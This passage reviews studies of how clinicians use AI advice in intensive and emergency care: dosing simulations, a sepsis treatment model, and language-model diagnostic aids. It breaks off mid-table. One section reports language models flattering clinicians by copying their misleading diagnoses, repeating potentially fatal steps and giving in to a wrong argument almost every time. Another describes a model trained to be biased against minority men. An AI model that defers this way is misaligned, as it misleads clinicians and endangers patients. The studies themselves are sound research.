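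Physicians looked back at the chart or the monitor no more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that the physicians made no visible attempt to work out what was wrong with the recommendation. But the physicians had studied the chart and chosen a dose only minutes earlier, so they may already have known enough to judge the advice. Someone who knows that the patient's heart valves are leaking, for example, doesn't need to read the chart again to reject a tenfold increase in noradrenaline.

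The explanations also contained little that could help clinicians recognise an unsafe recommendation. One described how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted change in the patient's risk of death. A third listed the measurements that had counted most, and the fourth listed the past patients who had most influenced the advice. For any given patient, all four were identical in the safe and unsafe versions. Nagendran and colleagues did this to keep the experiment simple, and they list it as a limitation. The simulation therefore can't show whether an explanation that exposed a faulty recommendation would have helped. In the respiratory failure study, the heatmaps did differ between the standard and biased models, but even those gave clinicians no significant protection.

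In the 2023 experiment, the explanation listed the five measurements that contributed most to placing the patient in a particular group. Adding it changed doses no more than the AI's recommendation did alone. Doctors took 83 seconds per case both with the explanation and with no advice, so they can't have spent long examining it. Some said the listed measurements made no physiological sense. This is awkward for designers, because a system that finds patterns doctors have missed will sometimes give reasons that doctors find implausible.

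Doctors' opinions of explanations don't reliably show how they use them. On the simulated ward, doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 overall, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at them. In the 2023 experiment, the ratings were low, around 2 out of 5, and didn't predict how closely doctors followed the advice that came with an explanation. Clinicians outside intensive care also seem to make little use of explanations. *AI Support Shifts Antibiotic Switching Decisions*, a summary of a 2025 study by Bolton, Wilson and colleagues, describes how UK clinicians used written cases to decide when to switch patients from intravenous antibiotics to tablets. They often disregarded incorrect recommendations but rarely opened the explanations.

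### How reassuring is the 83%?

ICU physicians caught most of the dangerous doses in the simulation, which took place in a setting similar to a real bedside. This is some evidence that they are a good safety check on AI dosing, but several features of the experiment made the doses easier to catch than they would be on a working ward.

Nagendran and colleagues say they deliberately chose extreme doses to find a lower bound on how often doctors follow dangerous advice. By that reasoning, the 17% of unsafe doses that physicians failed to stop is a minimum, and they should miss subtler errors, such as those tested in complex sepsis cases, more often.

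The procedure also helped, because every physician had to commit to a dose before seeing the AI's, which gave her something to compare it with. Hospital software might instead show its recommendation as soon as she opens the record. The researchers then asked her whether she would stop the dose, which itself prompted her to check for danger. Nobody was hurrying her, and no other patient needed her. She had also been told that the tool lacked prospective testing, which was a good reason to be suspicious of it. That suspicion might fade once a hospital had approved and installed the tool. Every physician received this warning, so its effect is unknown. If it did make physicians more careful, hospitals could give similar warnings.

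Some features of the simulation may have made the task harder than real practice. ICU physicians usually set a blood pressure target and let the nurse adjust the noradrenaline to reach it, instead of prescribing an hourly dose. The nurse would probably notice within minutes if a dose was far too high. The physicians in the simulation also couldn't watch how the patient responded and correct a poor decision, or change other parts of the treatment.

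Unsafe advice was also far more common on the simulated ward, where a third of the recommendations were unsafe, than it is likely to be in practice. In an earlier study, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four kinds of dangerous dosing, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure, and counted them in a large database of ICU patients. The AI Clinician recommended them at about 2.0% of the 984,269 decision points, and the human clinicians had chosen them at about 2.2%. Some of the human decisions may have been sound, because doctors sometimes tolerate low blood pressure in a patient who is otherwise fairly well.

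If only 2% of the advice were unsafe and physicians stopped doses at the same rates, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. Fewer than 6% of the doses they stopped would be unsafe, compared with 59% in the simulation. Physicians who kept finding that the doses they had stopped were acceptable might start to let more doses through, including unsafe ones. An hour-long experiment can't show whether they would.

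## Imperfect treatment advice in complex sepsis cases

Researchers invented the bad advice on the simulated ward, using extreme doses. A working system's bad advice will usually look more reasonable, and it may be most common for the patients doctors find hardest to treat. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, a preprint from October 2026, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues used hospital records to find where a sepsis model's recommendations were weakest. They then showed critical care physicians the model's actual recommendations for six difficult cases.

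### From similar patients to a recommendation

The model uses data from MIMIC-IV, a public database of ICU stays at a large US hospital, with each stay divided into four-hour periods. A neural network turns a patient's recorded data (age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, past treatment) into a list of numbers. The researchers trained the network by corrupting the records of about 21,000 patients and having it restore the originals, so it learned which features go together but not which treatments work.

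To advise on a new patient, the software finds the 100 past records with the most similar numbers, among patients with a similar degree of organ failure. It groups them by the treatment the patients received next. The 12 possible treatments combine four choices about fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic to remove it) with three about vasopressors (none, one, or several). The software then calculates the in-hospital death rate for each group and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate.

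When a hundred patients are divided among as many as 12 treatments, the groups are small. If one of 12 patients given a treatment died, the death rate is 8%, and a second death would have made it 17%. Doctors also give more treatment to sicker patients, which can make treatment look harmful. Matching patients by organ failure removes only part of this distortion. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) found that sepsis models tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the models recommended an approach doctors had hardly ever tried.

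The model in the 2026 preprint *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues) may have a similar tendency. Many of the 25 ICU physicians in training who saw its output objected that it favoured giving neither fluids nor vasopressors to two patients with low blood pressure.

### Testing recommendations on old records

Hospital records show what happened to patients under the treatment they received, which may differ from what the software would have recommended. Weighted importance sampling tries to correct for this difference by giving more weight to patients whose treatment matched the software's recommendation. If doctors chose the recommended treatment for only one in five patients of a certain kind, each patient who received it counts about five times, to stand in for the others. Patients who received something else count very little.

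The weights multiply over a patient's stay:

weight = product, over all periods so far, of (software's probability of choosing the treatment given) / (doctors' probability of choosing it)

The software's value is then the weighted average of the patients' outcome scores. Sivaraman and colleagues scored survival as +15 and death as −15, with small adjustments when organ failure improved or worsened. They calculated the doctors' value in the same way and subtracted it from the software's.

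On 6,928 patients not used in training, the software's value was 2.97 points higher than the original clinicians' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61, p = 0.003). Survival and death are 30 points apart, so if the whole difference came from survival, it would mean roughly ten fewer deaths per 100 patients. That would be an extraordinary gain for software that agreed with the clinicians on 67.6% of fluid decisions and 90.5% of vasopressor decisions, so the figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

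Even the direction of the difference is uncertain, because a few patients can dominate the average. Five matches in a row, each with a probability of one in five, give a weight of about 3,000. Sivaraman and colleagues capped the largest 0.1% of weights to limit this. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) used a related method on 500 patients. The effective sample size for two of its policies was one, so a single patient's record supplied almost all the evidence. Gottesman and colleagues used several such methods to compare a learned sepsis policy with physicians' decisions, random treatment and no treatment. The estimates varied too widely for them to draw firm conclusions about which was best.

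A harmful policy can also score well. The 2026 study's method of scoring outcomes comes from *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), which gives the example of software that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat them, so those who die despite treatment get weights close to zero and barely affect the average. Advice is supposed to change decisions where the software and the doctors disagree, but *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), written by the AI Clinician's developers, acknowledges that little can be inferred in those cases.

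### A smaller advantage in complex cases

Sivaraman and colleagues repeated the test for each of four definitions of complexity, using patients who met the definition for at least a fifth of their stay. A positive value in the third column favours the software, and the last column shows the difference between the software's advantage in these patients and its advantage in all other patients.

| Definition of a complex case | Share of patients | Software minus clinicians | Change in advantage |
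|---|---|---|---|
| Severe organ failure | 26.3% | +2.37 | −0.14 (p = 0.94) |
| Abnormal values in at least five body systems | 21.1% | −2.98 | −6.00 (p = 0.026) |
| At least four plausible treatments | 15.9% | −1.70 | −4.78 (p = 0.09) |
| Plausible treatments that differ widely | 39.9% | −1.43 | −4.83 (p = 0.026) |

The software's advantage was significantly smaller under two of the four definitions. None of the negative values in the third column is significant on its own, so the software may have been no worse than the clinicians even in these cases. The estimates for these cases are also the least reliable. When many treatments were plausible, the software and the clinicians agreed on only 58.6% of fluid decisions, which leaves fewer matching records to base the estimates on.

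Severe illness alone made almost no difference. A very ill patient can still have a fairly obvious treatment, whereas conflicting signs make the right treatment hard for both doctors and software to determine. The last two definitions in the table use the model's own output, so hospital software could apply them as it runs and warn doctors that a case is complex.

### Six cases and three ways of giving advice

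The experiment ran from October to December 2025 and included 228 US critical care physicians, 92% of them with more than five years in intensive care. One of the six cases was a 71-year-old man with heart failure and an infected gallbladder. He was on a ventilator and two vasopressors, and had received three litres of fluid in a day. His blood pressure had fallen, which might call for more fluid, but his lungs were getting worse, perhaps because he already had too much.

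Each physician treated four to six patients, choosing among 14 to 16 plans for each, and got no advice on one randomly chosen case. For the other cases, the researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice. One group saw a single recommended treatment. Another saw two or three "options to consider", which were the treatments with the lowest estimated risk of death. The third saw one to three "options to avoid", which were the treatments with the highest estimated risk.

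Five experienced specialists had rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the software's output. A choice counted as optimal if no other plan for that patient had a higher rating.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
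| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No kind of advice made physicians' decisions significantly better or worse than no advice. The only significant difference was between advice that gave the recommended treatment and advice that gave the options to avoid (p = 0.002). The odds of an optimal choice were 1.69 times as high with the recommended treatment as with no advice, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077).

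The evidence for a benefit depends on the choice of analysis. Sivaraman and colleagues had registered a plan to compare ratings across the full seven-point scale, but made the share of optimal choices their main result because it is easier to interpret. In the registered analysis, the odds ratio for the recommended treatment against no advice was only 1.22 (0.89 to 1.67), and the difference from the options to avoid was barely significant (p = 0.049). A supplementary analysis, which accepted "good enough" plans and adjusted for the quality of the advice, showed a significant benefit over no advice (p = 0.008). A benefit is plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

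The ratings are also a proxy for patient outcomes. In some cases even the best plan scored only 5, and the specialists discussed 28 of the 88 plans because their first ratings were more than three points apart. The disagreement among the Glasgow consultants suggests that a different panel might have rated other plans highest. Counting only top-rated plans as optimal also puts a slightly worse plan in the same category as a dangerous one.

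The researchers left out simpler cases, where they expected advice to have little effect, so the results can't show whether the software would reduce errors across all sepsis patients. About three-quarters of the physicians worked at university-affiliated hospitals, and all had volunteered for a study about AI.

### How physicians improved on poor advice

Physicians who saw a recommended treatment made optimal choices far more often than they would have by always following it. They chose the exact plan the software recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice. This shift was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor, which suggests some over-reliance. The results therefore don't fit the explanation that physicians outperformed the software by accepting its good recommendations and ignoring its poor ones.

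To look for partial influence, Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the plans on a grid with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other. A plan is adjacent if it matches the recommendation on one treatment and is one step away on the other. For example, if the software recommends one vasopressor and no fluid, one vasopressor with up to a litre of fluid is adjacent. They counted a move to an adjacent plan as advice adaptation.

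One of the patients is a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53. She has already had a litre of fluid, and there are faint crackles in her lungs. One available plan was to start a vasopressor only if fluid failed to raise her blood pressure. The software couldn't recommend this, because none of its 12 treatments included a condition. Yet physicians who saw its recommendation chose the conditional plan 24 percentage points more often than those who had no advice. (The comparison is rough, since only about 37 physicians treated each case unaided.)

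When the recommendation was poor, the share of physicians who chose an adjacent plan rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.09). When it was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3% (p = 0.003). The two changes differed significantly (p < 0.001), and Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians adapted advice selectively, according to its quality.

A less flattering explanation is that physicians may have reached good plans by moving part of the way towards poor recommendations, without recognising that the recommendations were poor. When the recommendation was poor, adjacent plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away (odds ratio 48.4, interval 13.6 to 172.6). If the best plan had been on the other side of the grid, the same partial move could have made the decision worse. The published percentages imply that the recommendation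 was good in only about two of the six cases, so the positions of a few plans could account for much of the pattern. The analysis was also post hoc.

Physicians who saw a single recommendation were more likely to say that it had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. In written comments, seven physicians said the advice had made them re-examine the case or think harder about it, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. This supports the researchers' view that a disagreement can prompt a fresh assessment, but seven comments are weak evidence.

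The other formats led to more straightforward mistakes. When the software listed poor plans as options to consider, physicians chose them in 17.8% of decisions, compared with 1.8% when unaided. Several physicians also found conflicting suggestions confusing.

Correct warnings against a treatment plan did little good because physicians rarely chose those plans anyway (5.2% without the warning and 5.0% with it). When the software wrongly warned against a good plan, the share of physicians who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The warnings therefore had more scope to do harm than good.

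### Negotiating with the AI Clinician

The idea of advice adaptation comes from *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), a study in which 24 ICU clinicians thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from the records. They decided the first case without advice and the other three with recommendations from a version of the AI Clinician. The researchers had picked moments when the software's recommendations differed from what most doctors had done.

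Seven clinicians ignored the software throughout. Three either accepted a recommendation whole or rejected it, depending on how sure they were, and two accepted at least part of every one. The largest group, 12 clinicians, negotiated by taking the advice on one drug but not the other, changing the dose, or delaying part of the plan. One didn't object to a recommended vasopressor but planned to start with fluids and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids didn't work.

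With advice, clinicians chose the same combination of fluid and vasopressor changes as the software about 42% of the time, compared with 33% without it. Their agreement with the choice that most senior physicians made unaided fell from 63% to 50%. But of the 36 advised decisions that differed from the senior physicians' choice, only six fully matched the software's. The advice may have moved some decisions away from usual practice without bringing them fully in line with the recommendation. None of these differences was statistically significant, and clinicians always completed the unaided case first.

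Some of the clinicians who negotiated were confident and experienced. The two most trusting clinicians were senior physicians, and two of the seven who ignored the software were not. Clinicians also had good reasons to change some recommendations. The software had grouped past doses into five levels, so it produced odd amounts. One was 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which a clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her".

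*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* later used the newer model and four of the six cases from the 2026 experiment. Its physicians often adapted recommendations that were more aggressive than their usual practice. When the software recommended a second vasopressor for a woman with pneumonia, one physician preferred to give fluids first and add the drug only if the patient didn't respond. Sivaraman and colleagues also found that merely mentioning a treatment could lead physicians to consider it. Of the 19 physicians whose screens mentioned diuretics for the man with the infected gallbladder, 12 considered them and nine gave them. Only one of the six physicians without advice considered them.

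### Why another experiment favoured less direct advice

Sivaraman and colleagues had expected less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from poor advice, partly because of earlier research. An experiment outside intensive care had found that gentler wording could offer this protection. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to send medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought he might turn violent.

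The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion. They also trained a language model, GPT-2, on 2,000 short sentences to make it recommend the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Some participants saw its output phrased as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw a descriptive flag on calls the model had marked for risk of violence, and no flag on the rest.

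Without advice, clinicians were no more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men than for others. With biased prescriptions, their odds of calling were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men (interval 1.06 to 2.25), and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention (1.01 to 2.21). With biased flags, neither disparity was significant. Biased prescriptions and flags differed most clearly in how far clinicians followed them. A prescription to call the police multiplied their odds of calling by 2.82 (1.81 to 4.4), whereas a flag had no detectable effect (0.87, 0.57 to 1.33).

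These results don't directly contradict the sepsis experiment, because the formats were different. A flag for violence describes the situation without recommending an action. "Options to avoid" sounds less prescriptive than a recommendation, but it is still advice about what not to do. The sepsis experiment had no purely descriptive format, such as a risk score without treatment advice.

Sepsis physicians also had more options than participants in the crisis-line experiment, who had to choose either medical help or the police and so could not adapt a bad recommendation. The physicians could change the amount of fluid, add a drug or wait to see how the patient responded.

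The sepsis physicians also had more to gain from reconsidering their cases, because they missed the top-rated plan more than half the time when unaided. The clinicians in Adam and colleagues' experiment showed no measurable bias on their own, so a format that didn't change their decisions was enough to protect them from bias. But weaker influence is a disadvantage when the advice is good, and flags from the unbiased model also swayed clinicians less than its prescriptions did (odds ratios of 1.57 and 2.74).

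An AI display can change a treatment decision in sepsis even if it only describes the patient and recommends nothing. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, one such display listed a patient's unusual features. For a woman with pneumonia, it listed a history of heart-valve disease, which would normally be a reason to limit fluids. Four of the five physicians who saw this checked further, found that the problem had resolved and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six who treated her without AI gave more than a litre.

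## Language models as diagnostic aids in critical illness and emergencies

The sepsis model that Sivaraman and colleagues tested could recommend only 12 treatments, whereas a language model can suggest almost any disease in the medical literature and give a page of reasons. A language model may therefore help most when nobody on the unit has thought of the right diagnosis. Several research groups have given clinicians real output from a language model, including its mistakes.

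### Residents and 48 published puzzles

In *A large language model improves clinicians' diagnostic performance*, Wu, Huang and He (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 48 hard-to-diagnose critical illness cases from journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They chose recent reports so that the answers would not be in the model's training data. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through intermediate steps before it answers.

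The researchers randomly assigned 32 critical care residents (doctors training in the specialty) either to see DeepSeek-R1's answer to each case or to work without it, with 16 in each group. Each resident handled about three cases, and both groups could use PubMed and medical reference works.

One patient was a 37-year-old man with fever, muscle pain, jaundice and failing kidneys and lungs, who had recently spent time near woods and rivers. DeepSeek-R1 correctly ranked leptospirosis first, a bacterial infection caught from contaminated water. It also listed the findings for and against alternatives such as hantavirus.

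| | Correct first diagnosis | Median time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Residents alone | 27% (13 of 48) | 32 minutes |
| Residents with DeepSeek-R1 | 58% (28 of 48) | 16 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 60% (29 of 48) | 48 seconds |

DeepSeek-R1's advice doubled the residents' accuracy (p = 0.006) and halved their time, but it didn't make them more accurate than the model itself. They would have scored 29 if they had always copied its first suggestion.

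The totals don't show whether the residents copied the model's answers. They may have accepted 28 of its 29 correct diagnoses and corrected none of its 19 mistakes. Or they may have corrected about five of the mistakes and rejected about six of the correct diagnoses, if they corrected mistakes at the 27% rate at which unaided residents solved cases. Near-total deference and independent judgement with a fair amount of under-reliance would therefore both produce a score of 58%. Wu and colleagues calculate that they would have needed a sample of 227 to compare aided residents properly with the model alone.

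The correct diagnosis was missing from DeepSeek-R1's list in 15 of the 48 cases. Over-reliance on the model would show most clearly in those cases, but the published results don't separate them from the rest.

The choice of cases probably explains part of the large gain. Doctors publish case reports about unusual patients, and a model trained on a wide range of text has its biggest advantage on those cases. The residents also worked from tidy written summaries without scans, and the researchers graded the answers themselves.

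### Two hundred consecutive admissions

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis*, instead studied ordinary patients, including all 200 eligible adults admitted to an emergency ICU in Guangzhou during 2023. Three interns with two to three years of clinical experience made a diagnosis from each patient's admission records, then saw DeepSeek-R1's answer and gave a final diagnosis. Three senior physicians agreed on the reference diagnoses without knowing the source of each answer.

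The interns were right for 136 patients (68%) on their own and 158 (79%) after seeing the advice. DeepSeek-R1 alone was right for 172 (86%). The interns' gain of 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 18) is about a third of the gain in Wu and colleagues' experiment. It's a better guide to what a unit might expect across its normal mix of patients.

DeepSeek-R1 correctly diagnosed 14 more patients than the interns who used it. The interns must therefore have misdiagnosed at least 14 patients for whom the model had given the correct diagnosis, plus one more for each model error they corrected. This means they relied on the model too little in at least 7% of admissions. In Huang and colleagues' data, the interns would have made fewer errors by always accepting the model's diagnosis, although the paper's call for safeguards against automation bias is reasonable.

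The interns' reported time per patient was 11.3 minutes alone and 7.0 minutes with the advice. This is puzzling because the aided procedure began with an independent diagnosis, so it should have taken at least as long. The shorter time presumably excludes that first step or reflects a second reading of familiar records. No group reconsidered its diagnoses without advice, so some of the gain in accuracy may also be due to a second look.

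### Stroke treatment and less experienced doctors

An ischaemic stroke happens when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Doctors can dissolve the clot with a drug or remove it through a catheter, but only some patients qualify, and the drug can cause dangerous bleeding. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether DeepSeek-R1 could help physicians choose a treatment. The study concerns emergency care, and the physicians worked from case records, not at the bedside.

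The researchers' software had DeepSeek-R1 summarise the patient's record, took it through four steps based on stroke guidelines, and limited it to four answers: the clot-dissolving drug, clot removal, standard medical treatment, or not an ischaemic stroke. On earlier cases, this raised the model's accuracy from 68.5% to 83.0%. Twelve physicians then made decisions about 161 new patients, with or without the model's output. A decision counted as correct if it matched the final decision of the hospital's specialist team.

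| Physicians | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.1% | 88.6% |
| Junior, not stroke specialists | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| Junior stroke specialists | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Senior, not stroke specialists | 66.7% | 85.0% |

The three groups listed separately in the table gained 17 to 25 points and ended up almost equally accurate. Yan and colleagues describe the improvements among senior and specialist physicians as more modest. The two experts among the twelve did not improve significantly, perhaps because they already made few errors.

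However, the team had chosen standard medical treatment for 112 of the 161 patients. A physician who always gave that answer would have scored 70%, higher than three of the groups scored unaided, but would have missed all 47 patients who qualified for the drug or clot removal. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the corrected decisions involved those 47 patients, or whether the model's remaining mistakes led anyone to give a drug that could have caused a haemorrhage.

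The size of the experiment is also unclear. Yan and colleagues write that a single physician judged each case once, which would make 161 decisions. They report that the odds of a correct decision were 2.86 times as high with the model, with an interval of 2.27 to 3.60. With 161 decisions, the interval should run from about 1.2 to 6.6. An interval as narrow as the published one would need around 2,000 decisions, which is close to the total if twelve physicians had each judged every patient. The benefit is probably real in either case, but the estimate is much less precise if there were only 161 decisions.

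*Bridging the experience gap* (2026) reports a similar levelling effect in the operating room. Junior anaesthetists became more accurate with DeepSeek-R1, and the difference in safety between them and their seniors was no longer statistically significant, though this does not show that they were equally safe. The model's errors included wrong doses, missed contraindications and misjudged timing of drug effects. Junior anaesthetists, who gain most from the advice, are probably also the least likely to notice such errors.

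### What a contest between AI and physicians leaves out

The most widely quoted results compare language models with physicians. In a 2026 study in *Science*, OpenAI's o1 model and two physicians diagnosed the same 76 emergency patients. Using only the information available at triage (the quick assessment on arrival), o1 was right for 67.1% of patients and the physicians for roughly 50 to 55%.

This is good evidence that o1 could offer useful advice, but it doesn't show how many errors physicians would make while using o1, even on the same patients. The percentages mean that o1 was right about 51 of the 76 patients. Suppose a physician was right about 42. If those 42 were all among o1's 51, she could at best have matched o1 by picking the better answer every time they disagreed. If the two overlapped as little as possible, both would have been right about 17 patients and only one of them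 about each of the other 59. She could then have ended up with anywhere from 17 to 76 correct diagnoses, depending on whom she believed about those 59.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored higher on written diagnostic cases than physicians working without it, but that giving physicians access to it did not significantly improve their scores. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, they randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose the cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

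The physicians in that trial had to write their own questions to GPT-4, whereas Wu and colleagues gave residents a complete answer to a carefully worded prompt. This may partly explain why the gain was two points in that trial and 31 in Wu and colleagues' study, though the residents also started from a much lower score.

GPT-4 helped physicians more in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), a trial of decisions about tests and treatment. The 92 physicians worked through five cases based on real patients, receiving information in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also took about two minutes longer per case, so their higher scores may partly reflect more time spent thinking.

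### When the second opinion repeats the first

Physicians change their decisions when a model disagrees with them. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment* (2025), Goh and colleagues showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The physicians made their decisions, then could revise them after seeing GPT-4's advice. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. As in the Guangzhou study, no comparison group reconsidered the case without the advice, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look alone.

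The chest-pain physicians committed to an answer before seeing the AI's opinion, which gives some protection against automation bias. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial released in 2025 and published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, Everett and colleagues compared showing clinicians the AI's opinion before and after they made their own assessment. They customized a GPT model to combine the clinician's assessment with its own and comment on both. Clinicians scored 9.9 points higher (4.7 to 15) than those with only conventional resources when the AI's opinion came first, and 6.8 points higher (4.0 to 9.6) when it came second.

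The three-point advantage for AI first was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). Based on that p value, the true difference could range from about two points in favour of AI second to eight in favour of AI first. Either order seems better than no AI on these written cases, but the trial doesn't show which order is better.

A clinician who types in her own view before asking a language model for a second opinion may change the answer she gets. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this with 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models, most of them at several settings, for a total of 21 versions. Each model received each case first without a clinician's input, then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. The instructions still told the model to do its own analysis.

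When the clinician's list was an expert list containing the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that some of this increase was copying. When the list was misleading and omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The size of this drop varied widely between models. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, lost 29.8 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

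GPT-5's accuracy at its lowest reasoning setting fell from 75.5% to 65.1% when a doctor shared a list of possible diagnoses that omitted the correct one. The chance that the model also missed the diagnosis therefore rose from about one in four to more than one in three. Doctors who have missed the diagnosis most need an independent view, but sharing their reasoning makes the model more likely to confirm their mistake.

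Lopez and colleagues wrote lists that were extreme versions of good and bad advice, but real clinicians' opinions also influenced the models. When the researchers ran GPT-4o on data from Everett and colleagues' trial, the share of its answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's list rose from 8.3% to 79.4% when the model was given that list. A clinician reading such an answer might mistake it for independent confirmation.

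The models also repeated misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these steps at least once in 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 11.1%.

Lopez and colleagues then had a scripted clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's diagnosis every time when it was wrong and the clinician was right, and 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis. A doctor who persuades GPT-4o has therefore learned almost nothing about whether she is right. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned at greater length switched in about 27% of cases when the clinician was right and 6% when the clinician was wrong. They rejected most valid corrections, but their agreement was much stronger evidence that the clinician was right.

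Simple changes to the prompt reduced the problem. Telling GPT-5 that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning restored the accuracy it had lost to misleading lists, without reducing the benefit of expert lists. However, this did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the potentially fatal steps.

For models that tend to agree with the user, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the AI's diagnoses before entering any human reasoning. Doctors could also write down their own judgement before reading the AI's answer, to keep it independent. The interns in Guangzhou followed roughly that order, though they could also discuss cases with the model. No clinician made a decision in Lopez and colleagues' simulations, so how many bedside errors the steering would cause is unknown.

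### Trials in working intensive care units

The MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup in Massachusetts plans to measure errors in real ICU patients. Its registered trial, *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes* (NCT07293078), will randomize about 1,000 adults, starting at two community hospitals. For half the patients, the admitting team will receive a ChatGPT-5 report with a main diagnosis, up to five ranked alternatives, further information to look for and suggested treatments. The team can use or ignore the report. For the other half, researchers may still generate a report but will not show it to the team.

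The main outcome is a composite of medical errors during the first seven days in the ICU, or until ICU discharge if sooner. Reviewers who don't know which patients had the AI report will judge the errors from the charts. The trial will also record deaths within 90 days, length of stay and days without a ventilator.

The design usefully keeps the AI reports that unaided teams never see. Researchers could use them to check how often these teams reach the AI's diagnosis anyway, and whether they avoid its mistakes. That would distinguish errors caused by over-reliance on the AI from errors in cases that are hard for everyone, which few experiments with written cases have done.

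Randomizing patients instead of doctors is more of a problem, because the same doctors may treat both groups. What a doctor learns from one patient's report could improve her care of another patient without one, which would make the AI look less useful than it is. The trial also excludes patients whose essential information is missing at admission, and errors may be especially common among them. The registration doesn't define which errors count towards the composite or how much weight trivial and dangerous errors will get.

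A thousand patients may be enough to detect a change in errors, but probably not a modest change in survival. If 30% of patients treated without the AI report died within 90 days (an assumed figure), the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 22%. That is a far bigger effect than anyone should expect from one report at admission.

The MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup had planned to start the trial on 31 December 2025, but the registry still listed it as not yet recruiting in May 2026. Data collection for the main outcome is due to finish at the end of 2028, so results are years away, and ChatGPT-5 will be an old model by then.

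*Generative AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support for Medical Intensive Care Unit Physicians*, a smaller pilot trial by Seoul National University Hospital, ended in May 2026. Its 15 participants alternated between work periods with and without ChatGPT and answered questionnaires on outcomes such as workload, confidence and satisfaction. These answers can show whether ICU physicians are willing to use a language model on a working unit, but not whether its advice changed the number of errors they made.

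## Language-model advice with deliberately inserted errors

A language model's real output contains only the mistakes it happens to make, so some researchers have inserted errors themselves to study how physicians handle bad advice. Their experiments used written cases or online tasks and mostly concerned general medicine rather than intensive care.

### Trained physicians and altered ChatGPT advice

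*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Every case came with a recommendation from GPT-4o, which the physician could read or ignore, and physicians could also consult their usual reference sources.

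Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received GPT-4o's error-free recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who didn't know which advice each participant had received then graded the answers. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

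| | All six recommendations sound | Three of six flawed | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
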